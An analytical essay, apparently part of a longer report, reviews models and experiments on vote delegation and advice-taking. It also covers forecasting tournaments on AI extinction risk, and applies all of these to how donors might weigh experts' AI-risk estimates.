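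Dhillon, Kotsialou and colleagues (2023), in *Information Aggregation with Delegation of Votes*, worked out how many members should delegate when a group has one expert and everyone wants the correct answer. The expert should have either their ideal weight, rounded down to a whole number of votes, or a bare majority, whichever is smaller. A researcher whose ideal weight is 3.4 times a donor's should therefore have three votes, their own and two delegated by donors. The table gives the resulting accuracy for the group of five and for a group with eight donors.

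| Donors who delegate | Researcher and four donors | Researcher and eight donors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2% | 78.0% |
| One | 79.2% | 80.7% |
| Two | 80.0% | 81.4% |
| Three | 80.0% | 80.7% |
| Four or more | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Log-odds weights, for comparison | 80.5% | 82.3% |

In the group of five, the researcher's three votes are a majority, so the researcher decides alone. The donors could get the same 80% by all abstaining. An expert can therefore be too well informed for delegation to help, because the best the group can do with whole votes is to let the expert decide, which doesn't require delegation. In the group of nine, the researcher needs at least two donors to vote the same way to win, and with delegation the group does better than it could with any mixture of voting and abstaining.

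A third donor in the group of nine should keep their vote. Delegating it would change the result only when five donors opposed the researcher and one agreed. The five donors' odds would then multiply to 7.6, against 6 for the other side, so the five would be more likely to be right. The ideal number of delegators doesn't depend on the size of the group, so it would still be two with 100 donors and one researcher.

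This is hard to arrange in practice, because the donors are identical and nothing determines which two should delegate. Dhillon and colleagues also found stable outcomes that are much worse. If everyone has delegated to the same poorly informed donor, no single person can improve the result by taking their vote back. Coordination is easy only when one person knows more than everyone else combined, as the researcher would with three donors or fewer. Each donor can then delegate regardless of what the others do.

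### When a few delegates collect most of the votes

In larger groups, the main danger is that too many people choose the same delegate. Suppose 101 donors who are each right 60% of the time all delegate to the same researcher, who is right 80% of the time. Each has chosen someone more accurate than themselves, but the group's accuracy falls from about 98% to 80%. If they spread their votes evenly over three such researchers with independent judgement, accuracy rises to 89.6%, and with five it reaches 94.2%. They need about nine researchers to match the accuracy of voting themselves.

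Delegation can concentrate many votes in one person, as happened in the German Pirate Party after it adopted liquid democracy software in 2010. *In Defense of Fluid Democracy* (Halpern, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) recounts that a linguistics professor received so many delegations that *Der Spiegel* likened his vote to a decree. The paper also describes a theorem by Kahng and colleagues about voters who choose among the people they know and delegate only to someone more competent. Any rule based on such local knowledge that improves on direct voting in some large groups makes the result substantially worse in others. A voter who sees only their own acquaintances can't tell that hundreds of others have picked the same delegate.

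Strnad describes a model by Bloembergen and colleagues in which everyone delegates to the most competent person they know. The more people each voter knew, the fewer delegates ended up holding the votes and the more often the majority was wrong. *On Rational Delegations in Liquid Democracy* (2018) analyzes a related model in which each voter wants a delegate who will vote for what that voter would prefer. It shows that average accuracy can be up to 50 percentage points higher or lower than under direct voting.

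Halpern and colleagues are more optimistic. In their models any voter can delegate to any other, and some choose to vote themselves. They proved that delegation does almost no harm in large groups, and sometimes helps, if the most votes held by any one person grows more slowly than the group and delegation raises average competence by a fixed amount. Both conditions can be met if less competent people delegate more often, even if they choose their delegates at random. So the benefit can come entirely from people knowing their own limits, even if no one can identify an expert.

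Kahng and colleagues proposed a different remedy, capping the number of votes one delegate can hold. Strnad notes that the cap in their proof is severe, allowing only a handful of votes per delegate even among millions of voters. In *Resilient Liquid Democracy*, Li and Pournaras (2026) instead propose hiding delegations until the vote is over, because people flock to delegates who already look popular. They would also let voters name backup delegates and cast their own ballot as a fallback in case all their delegates fail. In experiments based on real voting data, when popular delegates dropped out, this cut the share of votes lost from 26% to 3%.

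Spreading votes widely doesn't help if the delegates all make the same mistakes. Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues (2026), in *Liquid democracy under vote correlation*, studied groups that choose their delegates before a public report comes out and vote afterwards. Suppose the report is equally likely to be accurate or misleading. Donors are right 60% of the time in either case, while experts are right 90% of the time if it is accurate and 40% if it is misleading. The experts are better on average, at 65%. But a large group of donors voting for themselves would almost always be right, while a large group of experts would be wrong whenever the report was misleading. The safest rule that Gilbert and colleagues analysed is to delegate only to people who are more accurate than the voter in both cases, though there may be few of them.

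### Casting or delegating part of a vote

Much of the trouble comes from having to give away a whole vote. Strnad recommends partial abstention, in which people who are less sure cast only a fraction of their vote. In the group of five, the researcher would cast a full vote and each donor about 0.29 of one, which reproduces the log-odds weights and their 80.5% accuracy. The donors needn't be precise, since any fraction between a quarter and a half leads to the same decisions.

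Fractional delegation can do the same. If each donor gives a third of their vote to the researcher and casts the rest, the researcher has 2.33 votes and each donor has 0.67, a ratio of 3.5. But the donors must know who the expert is, how good the expert is and how much the other donors are delegating. With partial abstention, they only need to know how good they themselves are and agree on a common scale.

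The model assumes that people can judge their own accuracy, which Strnad acknowledges is a very strong assumption. A donor who is confidently wrong would cast a full vote. Donors whose mistakes are correlated also need to know about each other. If four donors rely on the same blog post, for example, each should cast only a quarter of their usual fraction of a vote.

### What the models leave out for AI risk and grants

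These models assume that someone knows how accurate the expert is, which is what people disagree about in AI safety. If the researcher were no more accurate than the donors, letting the researcher decide would lower the group's accuracy from 68.3% to 60%. The group of five should hand over the decision only if it thinks the researcher is right more than about 73% of the time. Log-odds weighting is a little safer, since it beats a simple majority if the researcher is right more than about 69% of the time.

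Measuring accuracy, like measuring calibration, takes many past decisions. A donor who is right 60% of the time still has a 5% chance of getting at least 16 out of 20 decisions right, and 16 is the number expected from the researcher. Twenty grants could take years to produce results, and even then nobody would know what the rejected proposals would have achieved.

Grofman and colleagues describe a way to estimate people's accuracy without knowing the right answers, by counting how often each person agrees with the majority. In the group of five, the researcher would agree with the majority about 76% of the time and each donor about 70%, so the researcher would eventually stand out. But if the four donors all follow the same source, they always form the majority, and the researcher agrees with them only 56% of the time. In a field where many people defer to the same few thinkers, this method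 would give the highest accuracy estimates to the people who defer most.

The models mostly assume that everyone wants the same thing. If the researcher wants the same outcome as a donor in three quarters of decisions and the opposite in the rest, the researcher would vote for what the donor wants only 65% of the time (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2). To that donor, the researcher's vote is worth only about 1.5 donors' votes instead of 3.4, too little to justify delegating a whole vote. Dhillon and colleagues do allow for partisans, who vote the same way whatever the evidence, and found that people who can't identify the partisans may delegate to them by accident.

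Log-odds weights also treat both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Suppose the group is voting on whether a danger is real, and three donors think it is while the researcher and the fourth donor think it isn't. The weighted vote comes out as "not real", but there is about a 36% chance that the danger is real. If ignoring a real danger would be far worse than taking an unnecessary precaution, the group should take the precaution anyway.

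Most decisions about AI risk and grants involve more than two options. A risk estimate can be anywhere from 0% to 100%, and a funder may have fifty proposals to compare. Grofman and colleagues note that groups can often break such choices down into a series of votes between pairs, but these votes can produce a cycle in which a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Grants also vary in size. Suppose a donor has $100,000 and is considering two alignment groups. If each group would do more with its first $50,000 than the other would with its second, the donor should fund both, but a vote on which proposal is better would never produce that answer.

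## Laboratory experiments on taking advice and delegating votes

Mathematical models specify how much weight an expert's opinion should get, but people may give it more or less. In psychology experiments, people usually adjust their own estimates too little towards someone else's. In more recent economics experiments, people who could delegate their vote to an expert did so too often.

### The judge-adviser design

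Most experiments on advice follow the same steps:

1. A participant, called the judge, estimates a number, such as the distance between two cities.
2. The judge sees an adviser's estimate of the same number. The adviser may be a person, a group or an algorithm.
3. The judge gives a final estimate, which can be the same as the first.

The usual measure of how much the advice mattered is the weight of advice:

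weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the advice, 1 means they adopted it, and 0.5 means they moved halfway. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, give the example of a judge who starts at 150, is advised 163 and settles on 155. The judge moved 5 of the 13 points toward the advice, so the weight is 5/13, or 0.38.

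*Advice taking when the stakes are high* (Løhre and Halkjelsvik, 2024) describes a typical experiment, published by Yaniv and Kleinberger in 2000. Undergraduates gave the dates of 15 historical events, such as the discovery of the Dead Sea Scrolls, then saw another estimate for each and answered again. They earned about $3.60 for taking part and up to $4.50 more for accuracy. They saw the advice whether or not they wanted it, and never met the adviser.

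Asking people for an estimate before they see advice can change their final estimate. People estimating calories gave advice more weight when they were not asked for their own estimate first. In a probability forecasting task, however, skipping that step made the final forecasts less accurate.

### How far people move

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. The mean weight of advice was 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42), meaning that participants moved on average 39% of the way from their initial estimate to the advice. Psychologists call this tendency to favour one's own estimate egocentric discounting.

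The usual benchmark is 0.5, because averaging is the best policy when judge and adviser are equally accurate and make independent mistakes. Falling somewhat short of it adds little error. If both are typically off by 10 points, averaging reduces the typical error to 7.1 points, and moving 39% of the way toward the adviser's estimate reduces it to 7.2.

Moving too little towards the advice adds much more error when the adviser is better than the judge. Suppose the adviser is typically off by 5 points. The judge should then move 80% of the way towards the advice, which gives a typical error of 4.5 points. In the studies that Bailey and colleagues combined, participants moved 48% of the way towards advisers whose description suggested high quality. A judge who did that here would typically be off by 5.7 points, which is worse than copying the adviser.

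Participants moved 37% of the way towards advisers with a neutral description and 32% of the way towards those who sounded like bad advisers, so they barely distinguished a bad adviser from an unknown one. Age, sex and living in a more individualist country made no detectable difference, although few of the studies included children or people over 65.

When participants knew nothing about the adviser's quality, they moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with a definite answer, such as a distance, and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones, such as sales forecasts. Estimates of AI risk are very uncertain, so people might move further on them than the overall mean suggests.

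The true mean may be somewhat below 0.39. Bailey and colleagues found signs that studies that found low weights were less likely to be published. Researchers also usually count a move away from the advice as 0, which raises the average. These moves are rare, but they could matter more on a divisive topic, where a disliked expert's advice might push some people in the opposite direction.

### Why people discount advice

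The simplest explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but not the adviser's, so favouring their own would be fairly rational.

Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, tested whether people favour their own estimates because they know the reasons for them. In the first of four experiments, 99 people estimated life expectancy in eight countries. They then saw each of their answers next to one supposedly from another participant, and could revise. For the sixth country, the experimenters secretly labelled the participant's own answer as the other participant's, and showed a made-up number as the participant's own. About three quarters of the participants didn't notice. If knowing the reasons mattered, these participants should have favoured their real answer even though it was labelled as someone else's.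 In all four experiments, participants who missed the swap favoured the number they thought was their own.

Participants in one of Trouche and colleagues' experiments discounted advice just as much under time pressure. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that people invent reasons for any number labeled as their own, since time pressure should make that harder.

Another possibility is that the first estimate acts as an anchor and people don't adjust far enough from it. The evidence on this conflicts. Trouche and colleagues cite an experiment by Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel in which people used others' opinions with little bias if they hadn't yet formed their own. But *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* cites studies in which people discounted advice they received before seeing the question, when they had no estimate to anchor on.

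People may also discount advice because they overrate themselves. Soll and Mannes found that participants overrated their own ability compared with their advisers', but still discounted advice even after the researchers corrected for this. In *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* (2011), participants knew how to average, and did so when combining two other people's estimates, but they often ignored advice when revising their own estimate.

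Trouche and colleagues suggest that people evolved to discount what others tell them, unless they have grounds to trust the source or hear a good argument, as a defence against people whose interests rarely match their own exactly. This would make sense for a donor hearing a risk estimate from someone whose salary depends on concern about AI. It makes less sense in a laboratory where the adviser has nothing to gain, though the habit may persist there anyway. The swapping experiments mainly count against rival explanations and don't test this one directly. Several of these causes could also operate together.

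People can give advice too little weight even when they are told how good the adviser is. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) had 89 people judge which way dots were moving, with advice from seven artificial advisers. The advisers differed in how accurate they were, how confident they sounded, and how well their confidence tracked their accuracy. Participants learnt the right answer after every trial. In the second of two experiments, the researchers also told them how good they and each adviser were. Participants relied more on better advisers, but still gave their own judgement and confidence more weight than was optimal. They fell furthest short of the accuracy they could have reached when they had the better advisers.

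### Ignoring, averaging and adopting advice

Weights on advice usually cluster around three points, because some people ignore the advice, some adopt it and others settle in between. A mean weight of 0.39 therefore doesn't mean that a typical person moves 39% of the way toward the advice. The mean would also be 0.39 if 39% of judges adopted the advice and 61% ignored it. If judges and advisers were equally accurate, each typically off by 10 points, these judges would still typically be off by 10 after hearing the advice, because none of them averaged the two estimates.

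Himmelstein and Budescu therefore use a model that first estimates the chances that a person declines the advice, adopts it or compromises, and then estimates how far the compromisers move. They applied it to data from three earlier studies. In one, people had estimated distances between European capitals and given less weight to advice that was very close to their own estimate or very far from it. The model suggests that people mostly declined the close advice, presumably because it hardly seemed worth changing their answer. In another study, people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than from a person because more of them adopted the algorithm's answer outright, not because the compromisers moved further.

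Researchers have since applied the model to over 100,000 judgements from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall, and full adoption was fairly rare. But responses varied widely between people and between studies, and in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised.

The two patterns would have different consequences for AI risk. Suppose 100 donors who think the risk is 1% hear an expert say 20%, and they give the expert's estimate a mean weight of 0.39. They might all end up at about 8%, or 39 might believe 20% while the other 61 still believe 1%. The average belief is the same, but in the second case the donors would probably disagree about whether to fund AI safety.

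### A game show with real money

People might take advice more seriously if a mistake cost them more than a few dollars. Løhre and Halkjelsvik tested this using five seasons of a Norwegian game show in which contestants could win up to about $10,000. Contestants had to guess, for example, how far a cow walks in 24 hours or how long a skateboarder takes to go down a bobsleigh track. To win a round, a contestant's guess had to be closer to the right answer than the average guess of the viewers playing along on an app, usually more than 200,000 people. Three times per show, a contestant could get advice from family or friends, from celebrities, or from the average guess of viewers in their home town, and then revise their own guess.

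The 49 contestants gave advice a mean weight of 0.58, slightly more than they gave their own judgment. They adopted it 22% of the time, ignored it 12% of the time and moved roughly halfway toward it 22% of the time. In the laboratory studies that Løhre and Halkjelsvik cite for comparison, people ignored advice 25% to 60% of the time.

It isn't clear that the money led contestants to give the advice more weight. They saved most of their advice for the later rounds, when more was at stake. But in the final round, where the pot averaged about a month's Norwegian salary, those with more to lose didn't give the advice more weight. The contestants had also asked for the advice, and they were on television, often with the advisers in the same room. The questions were also very uncertain, and 0.58 is close to the 0.55 that Bailey and colleagues found for uncertain questions in ordinary experiments.

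On questions where contestants took advice, their final guesses were off by an average of 22% of the answer scale, the same as if they had ignored it. Always averaging their own guess with the adviser's would have reduced this to 21%. The contestant and adviser had both guessed too high or both too low about 80% of the time, so combining their guesses cancelled out little of the error. Over all questions, the average guess of 200,000 viewers was only about two percentage points closer to the truth than a single contestant's guess.

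### Weight of advice on risk estimates

Experiments on advice mostly use distances, dates and prices. For probabilities near zero, the weight of advice depends heavily on the scale. Suppose someone thinks the risk of an AI catastrophe is 1%, hears an expert say 20% and settles on 5%. On the probability scale, the weight is (5 − 1)/(20 − 1), or 0.21, which looks like strong discounting. The alternative is to use log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), as the best voting weights do:

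| | Probability | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 1% | −4.60 |
| Advice | 20% | −1.39 |
| Final estimate | 5% | −2.94 |
| Weight of advice | 0.21 | 0.51 |

In log odds the same person has moved just over halfway, and there is no sign of discounting.

The scale also affects comparisons between sceptics and worriers. Suppose the expert in this example hears the sceptic's 1% and also settles on 5%. On the probability scale, the expert's weight of advice is 0.79, so the expert seems to have deferred almost four times as much as the sceptic. A study that reported only this scale might conclude that sceptics are stubborn and worriers are easily led. In log odds, however, the expert's weight is 0.49 and the sceptic's is 0.51, so each moved about halfway towards the other's estimate.

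Log odds suit questions about evidence, because a given piece of evidence shifts them by the same amount whatever probability a person starts with. Probabilities suit questions about money, because the expected harm from a catastrophe is twice as large at 10% as at 5%. The choice hardly matters for estimates between about 30% and 70%, but many estimates of extinction risk are well below that, so researchers need to state which scale they used and preferably publish the three numbers behind each weight.

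On either scale, tiny changes produce extreme weights when the first estimate and the advice are close. Someone who starts at 9%, hears 10% and answers 11% has a weight of 2 on the probability scale. If the first estimate and the advice are identical, the weight is undefined, and researchers usually drop the case. Someone who starts at 0% has no finite log odds, so researchers must exclude them or replace the zero with a small number, and the choice of number can change the result.

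### Two experiments on delegating votes

*Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?* (Mooers, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people delegate their votes well. It compared three rules: everyone votes, people may delegate to an expert, or people may abstain.

The first experiment had 300 participants, mostly students at Columbia University and Barnard College, who took part over Zoom in groups of five with one expert or groups of fifteen with three. A computer hid a prize in a green or a purple box and sent each person a message naming one of them. The experts' messages were right 70% of the time. Everyone else's were right between 50% and 70% of the time, and each person knew the figure for their own message. Non-experts then voted for a box or, depending on the rule, delegated their vote or abstained. Each delegated vote went to a randomly chosen expert. Everyone in the group benefited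 if the majority chose the right box.

Because all these probabilities were known, Mooers and colleagues could calculate how often people should delegate or abstain:

| Rule | Five people | Fifteen people |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes | 71.7% correct | 83.2% correct |
| Best use of delegation | 73.1% correct, if non-experts delegate 22% of the time | 84.3% correct, if non-experts delegate 16% of the time |
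| Best use of abstention | 72.4% correct, if non-experts abstain 40% of the time | 84.9% correct, if non-experts abstain 40% of the time |

In a group of five, only people whose message is less than about 54% reliable should delegate. If all four non-experts delegate, the expert decides alone and the group is right 70% of the time, which is worse than if everyone votes.

Participants delegated 2 to 3.5 times as often as they should have. In groups of five, even people whose own message was at least 65% reliable, nearly as reliable as the expert's, delegated over 37% of the time. Participants who could abstain did so about as often as was optimal in theory.

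Mooers and colleagues ran two versions of the experiment with each of two group sizes, which gave four comparisons. In three of them, groups that could delegate were right less often than if everyone had voted, while groups that could abstain were right at least as often in all four. None of these differences was statistically significant, which isn't surprising because the best possible gains were under two percentage points and the rules usually led to the same decision.

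The researchers simulated the experiment 100,000 times by repeatedly sampling the participants' real choices, and compared two rules only on decisions where they disagreed. Universal voting was right more often than delegation in 70% of simulations with groups of five and 67% with groups of fifteen. The typical margin was small. In groups of five, universal voting was right in about 54 of every 100 disagreements and delegation in about 46. Universal voting beat abstention in only 44% of simulations with groups of five and 31% with groups of fifteen. This experiment therefore favours abstention slightly over universal voting, and both over delegation.

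Participants might have delegated so much because they saw two numbers, such as 55% and 70%, and picked the larger. The second experiment removed the numbers. Mooers and colleagues recruited 550 people online and showed them 300 moving dots for one second. Only 3% or 5% of the dots moved together to the left or right, and participants had to say which way. The experts were the fifth of each group who had done best in recent rounds. Nobody knew exactly how accurate they or the experts were, so the researchers couldn't calculate an ideal rate of delegation.

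People still delegated far more often than they abstained, about half the time according to the researchers' regressions. Universal voting did best at every group size. Groups of five were right about 65% of the time, and the group of 125 was right 90% to 95% of the time. When delegation and universal voting disagreed, universal voting was right more often in 87% to 97% of simulated experiments, depending on group size.

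Delegation can hurt in the largest group because the 25 experts were only slightly more accurate than the average participant (59% versus 56%). If everyone's mistakes were independent, a majority vote among 125 people who are each right 56% of the time would be right about 91% of the time, while a majority vote among 25 experts who are each right 59% of the time would be right only about 82% of the time.

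Participants in the groups of five and fifteen also overestimated the experts, thinking they were right 71% of the time when the true figure was 63%. Their estimate of their own accuracy, 58%, was close to the true 59%. But overestimating the experts doesn't explain all the delegation. If the expert in a group of five were right 71% of the time and the others 58%, the expert would be worth about 2.8 votes under the log-odds rule, so only one of the four others should delegate. With the true figure of 63%, the expert is worth about 1.6 votes, so nobody should delegate.

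Mooers and colleagues describe a more encouraging experiment on liquid democracy, a 2025 study by Berinsky and colleagues. Groups of people who knew each other voted on general knowledge questions and chose their own delegates. The results suggested that votes went to more competent people without too many collecting in one person's hands. But the experiment was small, and delegation didn't make the groups significantly more accurate than universal voting.

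### Why people discount advice but delegate too much

These findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because the two kinds of experiment use different standards. In an advice experiment, a judge takes too little advice if moving further towards it would improve their estimate. In a voting experiment, a person can delegate too much even though the expert is more accurate than they are, because the group loses an independent opinion. Someone who is right 60% of the time should defer to an expert who is right 70% of the time if only the two of them are involved, but should keep their vote in a group of five.

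Mooers and colleagues think their participants made this mistake because they compared themselves with the expert and forgot about everyone else, or didn't realise how much information a group loses when many votes follow one opinion. Abstaining may avoid the problem because it makes people wonder who will be left to vote. They also considered whether people delegated because they feared that too many badly informed people were voting. If so, participants should have responded when they learnt how many others had delegated in the previous round, but they mostly didn't.

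The two kinds of experiment also offer different choices. A judge who thinks the adviser is slightly better can move slightly more than halfway toward the adviser's estimate, but a voter who thinks the same of an expert must either delegate the whole vote or keep it. In many advice experiments, judges also aren't told that the adviser is any better than they are, while in the voting experiments the experts are identified as experts.

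People may also delegate more readily when the opinion they are giving up is not their own. In the experiment with the boxes, a participant's "opinion" was a message from a computer, not an estimate they had worked out themselves. But this can't be the whole explanation, since people who had watched the dots themselves also delegated about half the time.

In experiments on both advice-taking and vote delegation, people often choose between two opinions when they would do better to combine them. They lose an adviser's knowledge when they ignore advice, and their own when they delegate a vote. A donor could make either mistake, by dismissing a researcher's risk estimate or by adopting it and forgetting their own doubts.

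### What is missing without an answer key

All these experiments depend on knowing the right answer. Researchers can call a weight of 0.39 too low because they can check how accurate judges and advisers are. If a study found that donors gave a weight of 0.2 to an AI safety researcher's estimate of extinction risk, nobody could say whether that was too little. The ideal weight might be 0.8 if the researcher is much more accurate than the donors, or close to 0 if the researcher's estimate is mostly noise.

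Participants in both voting experiments also didn't have to find the experts themselves, which is the hardest part of deferring. In the first, a computer picked the experts at random in each round and sent them more reliable messages. In the second, the researchers identified the experts afterwards as the people who had been most accurate on recent rounds. In both, any delegated vote went to an expert automatically. The participants also all had the same goal, while donors and AI experts may have different ones.

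People who can't check the right answers may judge advisers by how often the advisers agree with them. *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* reports nine experiments in which people chose between advisers. Participants often had strong preferences, although many never learnt the right answers.

Agreement is a poor guide to an adviser's accuracy, even in a simple case. Suppose a layperson is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions and everyone's mistakes are independent. They will agree on 56% of questions with an adviser who is right 80% of the time, and on 52% with one who is right 60% of the time. They would need more than a thousand questions to tell the two apart reliably. If the layperson is right only 40% of the time, they will agree more often with the worse adviser.

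Most of the advice experiments also give the judge only a number, without any argument for it. Trouche and colleagues cite several experiments in which people discounted advice less when they could exchange reasons with the adviser. A donor can usually ask a researcher to explain a 20% estimate, so they might well move further toward that estimate than a typical participant would. Whether they should depends on how well they can judge the explanation.

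## Forecasting studies of whose AI risk estimates deserve trust

Nobody can check an estimate of extinction risk in time to use it. But researchers can also ask the same people about events a year or two away, and see whether the most accurate forecasters agree about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to improve predictions, has done this with superforecasters and experts. It has also had people who disagree about AI risk argue for weeks or months, to see whether either side would move towards the other.

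### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Some of the experts worked on AI, and others on nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate change or existential risk in general. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had warned that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit such questions badly, because forecasters wait a long time to learn whether they were right and few near-term events reveal much about the long run. The new tournament therefore also rewarded people for explaining their forecasts and for knowing what others believed. It had four stages:

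1. Participants made their forecasts alone.
2. They discussed them in teams of only superforecasters or only experts.
3. They joined mixed teams and discussed them with the other group.
4. They read another team's arguments and gave their final forecasts.

The organisers could reward accuracy directly on questions that would resolve soon. For questions about dates after 2030, they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters will say. For example, an expert might put the risk of extinction from AI at 10% but predict that the typical superforecaster will say 0.5%. If that prediction is right, the expert scores well on it, whatever the true risk is. The organisers also gave prizes for good explanations.

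Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports the median forecasts. Catastrophe here means that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people survive.

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
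| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that AI experts thought extinction by 2100 about eight times as likely as superforecasters did. Months of discussion hardly changed this, although participants could earn money by being persuasive. If each side had thought the other well informed, both should have changed their estimates. Karger and colleagues suspect that participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, which is more tempting when no one can be proved wrong for decades. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

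Some participants gave more mundane reasons in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023). One said they had spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast, then often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the details by the time it came. Their dozen teammates were mostly anonymous. Another said they had never had a comment-thread conversation that changed both people's minds. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

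The experts' 3% estimate may also differ from what a typical AI researcher would have said. Only about 30 of the experts answered the AI questions as AI experts, and about 42% of the whole expert group had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One commenter suggested that experts who volunteer to spend months debating existential risks are probably more open to strange ideas than their colleagues.

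Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how the question is asked. In a separate survey of the public, asking for extinction risks as odds ("1 in ...") instead of percentages lowered the answers by about six orders of magnitude. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on superforecasters and experts, who are more used to thinking about such numbers, but the tournament didn't test this. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger also stressed that forecasts of such unlikely events are difficult to elicit.

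Reciprocal scoring, which rates forecasters on how well they predict other people's answers, is only weak evidence for the lower estimates. The best fifth of superforecasters on this measure gave a median probability of 0.088% for extinction by 2100, and the best fifth of AI experts gave 0.24%, but these groups had only 16 and 5 members. Superforecasters also did better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters. They are a small community and talk to each other a lot, so this may show familiarity with each other's views rather than knowledge of AI.

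The two groups disagreed much less about money than about probabilities. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among existential risks, both gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters put nuclear risk ahead of AI only when dividing $50 billion in a hypothetical world with no existing spending. A donor choosing between AI safety and nuclear security would therefore have got the same advice from both groups, but neither group was asked to compare AI safety with causes such as malaria nets.

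### Scoring the first 38 questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025), both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. The other three AI questions concerned scores on benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. Across all four questions, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

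The four questions aren't independent, because someone who underestimated how fast language models would improve would get all of them wrong. The evidence is therefore closer to that of a single question, on which the experts gave the true outcome two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. Multiplying the probabilities for the four outcomes would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but this overstates the evidence because it treats the questions as independent.

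Superforecasters made up for this on green technology, where both groups were too optimistic but experts were further off. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

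Superforecasters and experts both beat a sample of educated members of the public by a wide margin. The typical member of the public scored at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual superforecasters and experts did no better than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about things that change slowly.

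The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. If scores follow a bell curve, an individual would have to be in about the top sixth to do as well. A donor who can't tell which forecasters are best should therefore use the median of many forecasts instead of relying on one person's. However, the median was no more accurate than extending the trend.

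Other methods of pooling, such as Delphi studies, let experts see each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a three-round Delphi study in which 272 AI experts rated 24 risks. Sharing answers can correct blunders, but it also means that experts reach agreement less independently in the last round than in the first.

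### What a track record is worth

The institute was able to apply Goldman's track-record test by comparing participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their long-term risk estimates. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Someone who listened only to the most accurate quarter of participants would end up with much the same view of AI risk as someone who listened to everyone.

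Short-term accuracy may still be relevant to extinction risk. The scores rest on only 38 questions, most of them not about AI, and the participants were close together in skill, so luck could have hidden a real link. Predicting next year's benchmark scores and judging whether AI will kill everyone may also be different skills. Either way, the scores don't help a donor choose between 0.38% and 3%. Track records are more useful for ruling people out, since a forecaster who did as badly as the typical member of the public would be a poor choice for any question.

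Experts can be right that AI will improve quickly and wrong that it will be dangerous. This matters for a donor who might prefer the experts after giving the AI questions more weight than those about hydrogen. Hadshar reports a survey after the tournament that helps separate the two judgements. It asked for the risk of extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour, arrived by 2070. Superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%, so the ratio between them fell from about nine to six. Even if superforecasters had expected AGI by 2070 all along, most of the disagreement would probably have remained.

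More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. On one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. But on many of the short-run questions, forecasters who were worried about AI gave similar answers to those who weren't, so the results of those questions can't show which group is right about 2100.

### Eight weeks of argument between sceptics and worriers

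Some readers thought the tournament had failed to change minds because the superforecasters hadn't heard the best arguments for AI risk, or hadn't had time to take them in. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with 22 people. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and explained their views well. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which paid for the project, recommended some of them.

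*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an unusually thorough debate between people sceptical of AI risk and people concerned about it. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the typical concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side, in which each had to summarise the other's view. Most of the sceptics also attended question sessions with outside experts on AI risk.

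They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The table gives each side's median estimate before and after, and its weight of advice, calculated with the other side's first median as the advice.

| | Before | After | Weight of advice (probability) | Weight of advice (log odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
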